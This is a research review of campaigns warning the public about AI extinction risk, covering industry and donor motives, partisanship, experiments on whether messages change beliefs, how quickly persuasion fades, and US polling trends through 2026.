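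AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes a political version of the argument. It describes a speech in which European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the 2023 extinction statement and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. Within months she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. AlgorithmWatch doubts that the chief executives planned this in secret, and thinks they more likely noticed how well the message worked and kept using it. The events did happen in this order, but politicians had many other reasons to weaken the act, including pressure from businesses that never mentioned extinction.

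Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing is the clearest case of a warning combined with a sales pitch. Anthropic warned that AI had crossed a dangerous threshold and that there was no way back. According to Huxiu, the same page listed a price of $125 per million output tokens (fragments of text) for 12 organizations, including Apple and Amazon's cloud business, to use the model. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use. An honest company that had built a dangerous tool might also warn people and give defenders early access, so we can't tell from the page which motive mattered more. But the page does show that warning the public is compatible with making money.

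The companies' political spending is evidence against the idea that public alarm helps their business. Super PACs (political committees that can raise unlimited sums) backed by Meta and OpenAI figures attack safety advocates as "doomers", and OpenAI's head of global affairs has blamed the advocates' rhetoric for a Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home. According to reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, Build American AI launched a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. FLI's "Protect What's Human" cost less. Companies and investors would be unlikely to spend so much fighting a message that was good for business. They may like warnings that make their products sound powerful but dislike those that call for a law. If so, campaigners can make a warning less useful to the companies by saying what they want governments to do.

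If Chen is right that the donors Tallinn and Moskovitz hold much of their wealth in AI, a campaign that stopped AI development would make them poorer, but one that led to rules Anthropic could meet more easily than its rivals might make them richer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and critic of the company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates aren't raising the alarm in order to help the laboratories. But he saw a real risk that many are "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

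There is better evidence that warnings have drawn people into building AI. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI, by getting many people in the field interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but Yudkowsky did introduce DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, which supports the claim about funding. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk that later became public in court, Altman wrote that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk, who had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the year before, co-founded OpenAI that December.

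These statements show how a warning can backfire. Someone accepts that the technology will be extremely powerful and dangerous, doubts that anyone can stop it, and decides that they should be the one to control it. The founders had an interest in describing their motives this way, since building it for safety sounds better than building it because they wanted to. Even so, the same books probably influenced a few founders in 2015 more than they influenced public opinion at the time.

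It's much less clear that a campaign in 2026 would have the same effect. Very few people who watch a SciShow episode could start a frontier laboratory, and anyone who could do so has already heard of AI. The danger is greater with governments. An official who learns that superintelligence would give its owner decisive power might decide to build it before China does. Campaigns that stress AI's power but say little about why its makers might lose control of it are the most likely to produce this reaction.

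### Turning AI into a party issue

American voters often take their opinion on an unfamiliar subject from their party's leaders. If one party takes up AI safety, the other may reject it, and a treaty or strong federal law would then lack the votes to pass. Climate policy in the US followed roughly this course. A donor could therefore pay for a large increase in public concern and still make a law less likely.

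In 2025 ordinary voters had not split along party lines over AI. The Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey that spring, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans preferred rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. The parties differed much more on whether they trusted the US to regulate AI effectively. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans did, compared with 36 percent of Democrats, a gap that may mostly reflect which party held the White House.

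Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, saw the same pattern among politicians that November. The industry's new super PAC had chosen a Democratic candidate in New York as its first target, yet the president's own agenda faced anger from both parties. The super PAC has said it would support both Democrats and Republicans. Ben Cumming of FLI boasted to The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were on the same side.

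The signs of division in 2026 come more from leaders than from voters. Merve Hickok, who blames both camps' money for polarizing the field, said policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or, like the Trump administration, to resist. On the left, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on data centers. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* commented that the populist moment wasn't working out quite as traditional safety advocates might have hoped. Safety groups have also started spending heavily on elections (Curi 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*), which gives candidates a reason to take sides.

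The 2025 polls can't show whether voters have since followed their leaders, because they predate both the September panic and the midterm elections. They do show that several years of donor-funded warnings had not made AI a party issue by then. Voters are probably most likely to split by party if a popular politician takes up the cause or attacks it. Donors can't control that, but they can decide whether their grantees work with both conservatives and progressives from the start. Humans First tried to work with both, and its critics called the effort an infiltration of the right.

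### What both sides could accept

The two camps accuse each other of much the same thing: paying people to speak while hiding who pays. So they share a standard, even if neither has fully kept to it. Meeting it requires telling viewers which organization paid and, where a few donors provide most of its money, who those donors are. An "advertisement" label isn't enough, as the influencers for Build American AI showed, and neither is the name of an agency.

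Control of the script matters as much as the label. Hossenfelder objected to an offer that specified what she should say and how she should look while saying it. The blog's defense of such grants excludes people whose audiences pay for independent judgment. It allows grants to journalists that cover travel or research and leave the conclusion open. A sponsor can apply the same rule to a video by choosing the subject and checking the facts, but letting the creator reach any conclusion, including that extinction is unlikely. ControlAI's money didn't stop Green from telling a newspaper that extinction is unlikely.

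Critics also want evidence that others can check. According to Fortune (2026), the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he gave no specific instances of negligence that anyone could correct. Safety groups should find this demand easy to accept, since documented incidents also persuaded Engagious's focus groups better than warnings from famous people did. But meeting it would rule out some effective material, such as the 96 percent figure quoted without its conditions.

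Other methods will remain disputed even with full disclosure. AIGSI × AISGF, a joint pitch by two safety groups, offers targeted advertising and a chatbot that argues for the danger of AI and records which arguments work best for which demographics. It calls this "automated x-risk-pilling". The groups say the arguments are valid and rigorous, and political campaigns have long tested their messages similarly. But people who learn that the chatbot chose its arguments to suit their age and sex may feel manipulated, even if the arguments are sound.

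Disclosure also wouldn't satisfy Weiss-Blatt, whose main complaint is that a few people fund so much of this work. Only a larger number of independent donors would address that, and Coefficient Giving has been asking for them for its own reasons.

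## Do articles, videos and events change what people believe?

Donors who pay for warnings about AI and critics who call them propaganda both assume that the warnings change people's minds. The cheapest way to check is to ask people a question, show them an article or video, and ask them the question again. Researchers call this a pre-post design. It has no comparison group of people who saw something else.

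Little else is likely to affect participants during a fifteen-minute session, so a change in their answers must come from the message or from the survey itself, and it's hard to tell which. Suppose someone puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent, reads an article arguing that the danger is serious, and is then asked again. They can easily guess what the researcher hopes to see, and may raise their number to be helpful or to prove that they read the article. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Answers also drift randomly, because few people have a settled view of that probability.

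A randomized experiment assigns people by chance to see the message or not. Drift affects both groups alike, so it cancels out when they are compared. Demand effects are still possible, because anyone who has just read an alarming article can guess its purpose and may give the answer the researchers seem to want, but people who are asked only once have no earlier answer to revise.

Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a small pilot in which about 100 people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned, and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. The survey could easily have encouraged these answers, because it is awkward to say that warnings made no difference right after reading them.

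### The Existential Risk Observatory's early studies

In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory published two studies that surveyed people before and after they saw messages about extinction from AI. Almost nobody had measured reactions to such messages at the time. For the first study, in December 2022, it recruited 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten groups of 50, through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. Each group read or watched one news item.

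The Observatory measured awareness by having people rank three likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years, before and after they read an article or watched a video. In the first study, an average of 40 percent of participants added AI to their list afterwards or moved it up, with a range of 26 to 64 percent depending on the article or video. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos raised the estimate by 4.8 points more than articles did.

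The 40 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Only about 7 percent of participants had named AI beforehand, so nearly all of them could have added it, but most didn't, even though they had just read or watched something about AI causing extinction. The Observatory also counted every rise in a participant's probability estimate as a success and every fall as no effect. A reader suggested using the average change instead. If people changed their answers at random, the changes would tend to cancel out in an average, but a count of rises alone would still look positive. The increase from 13.5 to 20.3 percent is therefore better evidence, though part of it may be a demand effect.

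Participants who became more aware of the danger widely favored government regulation, but support for military involvement in AI development didn't rise. This is relevant to the worry that warnings about AI's power will encourage governments to race to develop it.

The second study, in April 2023, used seven items and 350 Americans, again in groups of 50. This time the Observatory also asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Average concern rose by 1.5 points for items from *The Economist* and CNN, by 1.3 for CNBC and two pieces in *TIME*, and by 0.9 and 0.7 for an article and a video from Fox News. Awareness rose in 52 percent of people shown the *Economist* item and about 30 percent of those shown a Fox item.

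The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade better. More than 80 percent of participants had some trust in the four other outlets, compared with about 58 percent for Fox. But people on Prolific are unusually liberal. A commenter on the first study reported that 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Fox items might have done better with Fox's own audience, the audience a funder would be paying to reach.

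Trust in the outlet also seems an incomplete explanation, because the two pieces in *TIME* had very different results. Yudkowsky's raised the average estimate of the likelihood of extinction by 11 points, while the one by Barten and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raised it by about 4. With 50 readers per article, some of that gap could be chance. The four-point gap in awareness between *The Economist* and CNN amounts to two people.

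When each group sees only one item, nobody can tell which of the item's features mattered. Readers of the first study disagreed about why a CNN video had done so well. One credited Stephen Hawking, who appeared in it, and another credited how well James Barrat spoke.

### An argument about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) reports a survey that was rougher than the Observatory's studies but included a useful check they lacked. About 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, both before and after reading one of eleven arguments. Ten of the arguments were about the danger. The eleventh, which served as the check, had the same introduction promising an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute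 a lot to music production.

In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 points. Two of them were less effective than the control argument, about music, at getting people to raise their estimates, and participants rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven. One person rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. Some of these answers are plainly noise, which researchers could not have detected without a control argument.

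The result also depended on whether people saw counterarguments. In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. Without the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. The first round was very small, but public debates normally include counterarguments, so a test that leaves them out will probably overstate a campaign's effect.

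The argument from expert opinion did worst. It was that experts put perhaps a 5 percent chance on extinction, and a commenter suggested that readers moved their own estimates toward that number. This is plausible, because the average estimate before reading was 24 percent. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand were the most effective, ahead of those about AI as a rival species or agent.

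The Observatory's items may have raised estimates about five times as much because a full article or video can do more than a single argument, and because its participants started from a lower estimate. The answer format also matters. AI Impacts got lower answers when people chose from a set of ranges than when they typed a number, and more movement in both directions when they used a slider. Since a change of a few points in someone's estimate of extinction risk can depend on the answer format, a donor shouldn't multiply it by a million viewers.

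### An evening at Harvard

Events give a speaker more time, and the audience can respond. In March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares answers from 89 of the about 180 attendees, who completed anonymous surveys both before and after the event.

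After an hour's conversation, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. The size of that increase mostly reflects the form of the question. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, so the median could only stay where it was or jump to the middle of another range. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

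| Familiarity with the subject before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, which fits the common-sense view that an argument has the most effect the first time someone hears it. But the groups were small. Nine of the 15 newcomers moved up, and the 20 percent of experts who moved down were two people. Kestin and Soares call the evidence about experts weak. They suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, for example that language models might absorb human values from human text.

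Another problem with the comparison is that the organizers asked about prior familiarity only in the survey after the event. People who had just changed their minds might have concluded that they had known little about the subject, which would make newcomers seem easier to persuade than they were.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book and wasn't typical. Before the talk, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates who were asked about the same sentence in 2024. Afterwards 96 percent agreed, a net gain of two or three people. The talk did more to strengthen agreement, raising the share who strongly agreed from 73 to 85 percent. Forty people answered only the first survey, and anyone who disliked the talk enough to leave early would be among them. Soares was both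 the speaker and an author of the study, although the survey questions came largely from earlier work by others.

The evening may have been an excellent recruiting event, because people who already agree and now feel more strongly might be ready to volunteer or change jobs. But it is weak evidence that such events persuade people who are undecided.

### Randomized experiments on warnings of catastrophe

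Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which is the best estimate of how much such headlines change beliefs. The average would rise by that much if a quarter of the readers moved up one point and the rest did not change their ratings. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite the headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

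The third experiment also asked for the rating on a scale from 1 to 10. The increase there was 0.31 points, which was proportionally smaller and no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if none were true.

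In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. That result was weaker in the third experiment. If the effect is real, the headlines may have given people a general sense that AI is powerful rather than a specific belief about extinction. Campaigners who want to change beliefs about extinction should test for that separately.

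*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, compared different ways of giving the same warning. A grant from the funding program Lightspeed Grants helped pay for the 1,200 American participants, who were randomly assigned to a control group or to read one of three articles. Each article explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the risks, another focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

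The frightening article raised the perceived risk of extinction most, followed by the mixed one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9 percent of people who read the frightening article chose the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The share who chose the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. The frightening article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

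All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. They don't establish the claim, made in an automatic summary on the forum where Johanna posted the results, that hope creates greater support for regulation. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and were more likely to think regulation would work, so the safer conclusion is that a warning can win support for a regulator without being frightening.

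Johanna warned readers that the study had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Otto Barten of the Observatory pointed out in the comments that, with only one article for each emotion, some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The comparison with the control group is more reliable than the comparison between fear and hope, because it tests only whether reading a warning has a different effect from not reading one.

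### Do they change what people want governments to do?

Several larger experiments have tested messages about AI's effects on jobs, safety and daily life. They measured political opinions more thoroughly than most of the extinction studies did, but they don't show what a message about extinction would do.

In May 2024, researchers assigned Americans to read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, a similar article on its risks, or, in the control group, only a short definition of AI. They analyzed answers from about 3,000 people. The article on risks, which covered matters such as medical errors, surveillance and schooling, lowered support for further AI development by 0.67 points on a scale from 1 to 7. It raised the perceived importance of federal regulation by only 0.21 points. It also lowered trust in science and technology by 0.22 points, which donors who care about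 science might not want.

The size of these effects is a little uncertain. The researchers dropped people who spent less than 30 seconds on either article, but the control group had no article to skim, so the people left in the article groups may have been more attentive. An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used one sentence for its positive message and one for its negative message, which warned that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Among people who read the warning, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of those who read neither sentence. Pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference. Many people will take in only about a sentence from an advertisement, so the three-point gap may be a better guide to the effect of advertising than the result for a 400-word article.

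The largest experiment is about automation and jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation, and a control group read none. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they gave it far more attention than most people give a video in their feed.

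In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also raised worries about job losses, mostly among people who had started out optimistic.

The general wish for intervention didn't translate directly into support for particular policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. Apparently, reading anything about the subject made people a bit more inclined to endorse policies on a list. A funder who wants support for one specific law can't assume that a general warning will produce it.

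Positive messages about AI can also change opinion. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*). But in the experiment with mock news articles, the positive article had no such effect, so the result may depend on the subject or the wording.

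There is less evidence on video than on text, although funders now spend heavily on video. A trial registered in June 2026, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, randomly assigns people to one of three video conditions and measures their support for AI regulation. The trial is mainly about jobs and wealth, so it won't show what effect videos about extinction have.

### How quickly persuasion fades

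Most of these researchers measured opinions within minutes of the message. Political scientists have been studying what happens afterwards for longer, and their results are discouraging for anyone who buys advertising.

The best-known experiment took place in Texas in 2006, during Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) worked with about $2 million of television and radio advertising. They randomly chose when the television advertisements would start in each area and how many would run, and surveyed voters by telephone. According to Washington Monthly (2012), every 1,000 gross rating points, enough for the average person to see an advertisement about ten times, raised Perry's share of support by 4.73 percentage points that week. A week later the effect was −0.17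 points, indistinguishable from zero.

J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, calculated the cost per voter persuaded. The maximum volume of advertising in Texas cost about $3 million a week. Moving 5 percent of 14 million voters would mean persuading 700,000 people for less than $5 each, but they would all later change back. ControlAI's $50 million plan would buy fewer views per American adult in a year than 1,000 rating points would have given the average Texan in a week.

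The effect of advertisements faded slightly more slowly in other campaigns. In a study quoted by Washington Monthly, Seth Hill and colleagues found that 50 to 75 percent of an advertisement's effect in the 2000 presidential election disappeared within a week, and almost all of it within two weeks.

Advertisements about issues resemble AI campaigns more closely than advertisements for candidates do. *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* (2021) describes an experiment in which 31,404 voters received three weeks of television advertisements from interest groups about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people. The researchers surveyed voters while the advertisements were running, one day after they stopped, or three days after. The surveys appeared unrelated to the advertisements, which largely removes the demand effect. Voters remembered seeing the advertisements and remembered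 a fact from one of them, but three of the four advertisements hardly changed opinions, and the effect of the fourth was gone within a day.

Better wording may not make messages much more persuasive. Climate Advocacy Lab's *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* summarizes 59 randomized experiments in which political ads had small average effects regardless of the message, sender or audience. *How Campaign Ads Stimulate Political Interest* reviews field experiments and also describes effects on votes as very small or very short-lived.

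Newspaper opinion pieces are the main exception. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reports two randomized experiments with five pieces. Readers' views on the policy in question moved by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the change lasted at least a month. An opinion piece gives reasons that a reader can recall later, while a 30-second advertisement mostly leaves an impression. These results make the Observatory's early preference for newspapers look better than its small readership figures suggested. However, the experimenters gave participants the pieces to read, whereas most newspaper readers skip most opinion pieces.

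Campaigns about AI could differ from all of these because opinions about extinction from AI may be less settled than those of voters in an election, who hear from both sides every day and often have a party to return to. That could make people easier to persuade at first but also easier to win back to their earlier view, as AI Impacts' counterarguments suggest.

### A worked example

How quickly an effect fades matters more than its size on the day. Battiston and colleagues found that their pessimistic statement raised demand for political intervention by 6.7 percentage points, or 67 more people per 1,000 readers. The table shows how many of those 67 would still want intervention later under different assumptions. The first two take the range from the 2000 election study and assume that fading continues at the same weekly rate. The last uses the Observatory's assumption that about half the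 effect of a media item persists.

| Time since reading | Half fades every week | Three-quarters fades every week | Half fades in the first week, the rest lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 week | 34 | 17 | 34 |
| 2 weeks | 17 | 4 | 34 |
| 4 weeks | 4 | 0 | 34 |
| 8 weeks | 0 | 0 | 34 |

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found no difference between those who had read the statements and those who had read none. This result fits the first two columns best but doesn't exclude the last. With roughly 750 people in each group, the researchers would probably have noticed if all 67 had remained, but could easily have missed 34. The American election and the collapse of the German government also happened between the two surveys, and may have overwhelmed any effect of reading a paragraph about robots.

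Repetition can make up for fading, but only while the funder keeps paying for it. If people read a new statement every week, each reading had the same effect, and half of that effect faded weekly, the total effect would grow until each week's loss matched its gain. The number of extra supporters per 1,000 would then swing between 67 just before a new statement and 134 just after it. If the funder stopped paying, the number would fall to about 4 within five weeks of the last statement. In practice, the tenth statement would probably have less effect than the first.

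A cheaper remedy is to release the message shortly before the decision it is meant to influence. If a donor wants people to call their senators before a vote, the effect needs to last only a few days. Changing how a country thinks about AI over five years requires either messages with lasting effects or an organization that keeps in touch with the people it has reached.

### Which outcomes move

The evidence is strongest for opinions on the day and weakest for what people do.

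| Outcome | Change soon after the message | Later | How firmly shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 40% of participants added AI to a list of extinction threats or moved it up (Existential Risk Observatory) | Not measured | Weakly, because there was no comparison group and the item had just supplied the answer |
| Estimate of risk | About a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (Hoes and Gilardi) | Not measured | The direction is firm, the size is not |
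| Support for policy | 6.7 points more demand for intervention (Battiston and colleagues) | No difference after two months | Firmly on the day for messages about jobs, less so for extinction |
| Action | No increase in willingness to sign a petition (Battiston and colleagues) | Not measured | No sign of a gain, from one large experiment |

Awareness may last longer than the other effects, although the studies of it are the weakest. Learning that serious researchers expect AI to threaten human survival is more like learning a fact than adopting an opinion, and the voters who received television advertisements still remembered a fact after their opinions had returned to where they started. Nobody has checked whether the Observatory's participants still list AI a month later, though such a study would be inexpensive to fund.

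Johanna's participants had somewhat stronger intentions to read or talk about AI risk after the hopeful and frightening articles, but far fewer people act than say they will. Battiston and colleagues offered people a choice of three real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43 percent said they would sign one, but about 3 percent of the sample did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. The survey company had insisted on putting the link at the end of the questionnaire, which must have reduced the number of signatures. Even so, funders should be wary of tests like that of Trippenbach and colleagues, who asked people which messages would make them act.

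The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic statement reduced it by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5. Battiston and colleagues conclude that turning AI into a political issue makes people less ready to mobilize, but the detailed results are more encouraging for safety campaigners than that suggests. The balanced statement mainly reduced signatures for the petition in favor of AI, while the optimistic statement mainly reduced them for the petition against it. Hearing only the industry's side therefore discouraged people who wanted protection from AI, but hearing both sides didn't noticeably do so.

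Of the people who actually signed a petition, 52 percent chose the one that called for both promoting the technology and protecting workers, 36 percent chose the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. The researchers couldn't link signatures on the website to the statements people had read, so even this experiment can't show whether a warning led anyone to sign.

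## Has the public become more worried, and did campaigns cause it?

Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked the US public the same question, which can show changes in national opinion that experiments on single messages can't. It asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts how many name AI without a prompt. The share was 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in the latest survey published by the end of August 2026.

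"Robots" and "computers" count as AI in this series, but "technology" doesn't. For each survey, the Observatory recruits 300 adults through Prolific who live in the US and speak fluent English. It warns that some respondents don't take the questions seriously and that some answers contradict each other. It doesn't consider the 34 percent very meaningful by itself.

### Is the rise real?

With a random sample of 300 people, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is 4.8 points for a share of 24 percent and 5.4 points for a share of 34 percent. Awareness could therefore have been anywhere from 19 to 29 percent in December 2025 and from 29 to 39 percent in 2026. The margin on the difference is about 7 points, so awareness probably rose by 3 to 17 points. If awareness hadn't changed, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1 percent of the time.

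There is weaker evidence that the rise in awareness has sped up. Awareness rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about 1.25 points a month after that. Both rates depend on the December 2025 survey. If that sample happened to include too few people who think of AI, it made the earlier rise look too slow and the later one too fast. Even if the true pace had been steady, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in seven. The Observatory calls the acceleration more speculative than the rise.

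These calculations assume a random sample, but Prolific's participants are volunteers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, leaves out all polls of volunteers because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 percent did.

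A constant bias would distort the level of awareness more than the trend. But a sample that leans liberal could distort the trend too, because concern has grown mainly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Concern would have risen by 14 points in a sample with three liberals for every conservative, compared with 9 points in an evenly divided sample. People on Prolific lean liberal, so the Observatory's series may exaggerate the national rise.

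Weighting the answers would reduce this problem. Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults on Prolific almost the same question in the summer of 2024, and weighted the answers to match the population by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. It estimated that 9 percent of British adults would name AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear weapons.

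### General worry rose earlier

Pew's measure of general concern about AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, while the Observatory's figure almost tripled. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives Pew's figures for the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since.

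Both results can be right. Someone who worried about cheating or jobs in 2023 may since have started to worry about extinction too, which would change their answer to the Observatory but not to Pew. Pew's question also doesn't capture growing concern among people who were already more concerned than excited.

The alarming news of 2026 didn't make Americans more pessimistic about how AI would affect their daily lives either. In March, 55 percent expected more harm than good. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 53 percent in late September, after a summer of incidents with AI agents and the panic over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

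Most people also wanted slower development before that summer's incidents. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71 percent said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64 percent in an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults in late September. The pollsters used different methods, so the lower September figure doesn't show that opinion softened.

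Support for regulation is broad. Quinnipiac University found that 86 percent of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

### How the wording changes the answer

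Surveys of Americans about AI and human survival have produced shares from about a third to nearly three-quarters, depending on the question.

| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
| How concerned are you that a technology will cause the end of the human race? | 41% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov, March 2026 |
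| Which three events are most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years? (no list offered) | 34% named AI | Existential Risk Observatory, summer 2026 |

Wording probably explains much of the difference between the first two results, because it's easier to feel somewhat concerned that something "could potentially" happen than that it will. But YouGov asked about any technology, not specifically AI, and asked before the incidents and the resignation. Roser overstates the result by saying that the 73 percent "believe there is a risk", because the question asked about concern and already described the danger. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports another September poll, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

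People are more likely to name AI as a possible cause of extinction when they choose from a list. When YouGov gave British respondents a list in 2023, 17 percent chose AI or robots, almost twice the 9 percent who named it unaided in Rethink Priorities' survey. The opposite was true of climate change, which 38 percent chose from the list and 58 percent named unaided. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people find extinction from AI plausible only once someone mentions it, or think of it but worry that writing it down would look silly. If the second explanation matters, part of the rise in the Observatory's figures may come from people who already had the idea and are no longer embarrassed to say it. This could happen quickly after well-known researchers say the same thing on television.

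Offering a middle option also makes a large difference. In Pew's survey, 9 percent of Americans said they were more excited than concerned about AI, while 37 percent chose "equally concerned and excited". Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, without a middle option, and 34 percent expected more good. A campaign and an AI company could each quote an accurate figure and give opposite impressions of how many people like AI.

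When Quinnipiac University offered four options for the pace of AI development, 47 percent of respondents chose to slow down and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, a total of 77 percent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, more than half thought slowing down would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, which is discouraging for groups that want a ban.

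### AI is still not what people vote on

In the midterm elections of November 2026, less than two months after the panic, other issues came ahead of AI. About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues, including AI, healthcare, immigration and war.

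Surveys before the election showed the same pattern. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top concerns in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that the economy came first among supporters of both parties. An AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026).

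The Public First poll of 15 countries, in which AI ranked ahead of immigration, is consistent with this. Respondents could choose several concerns for the next five years, so they could pick AI without leaving out food prices. The results suggest that many people expect AI to matter a great deal but don't yet base their votes on it.

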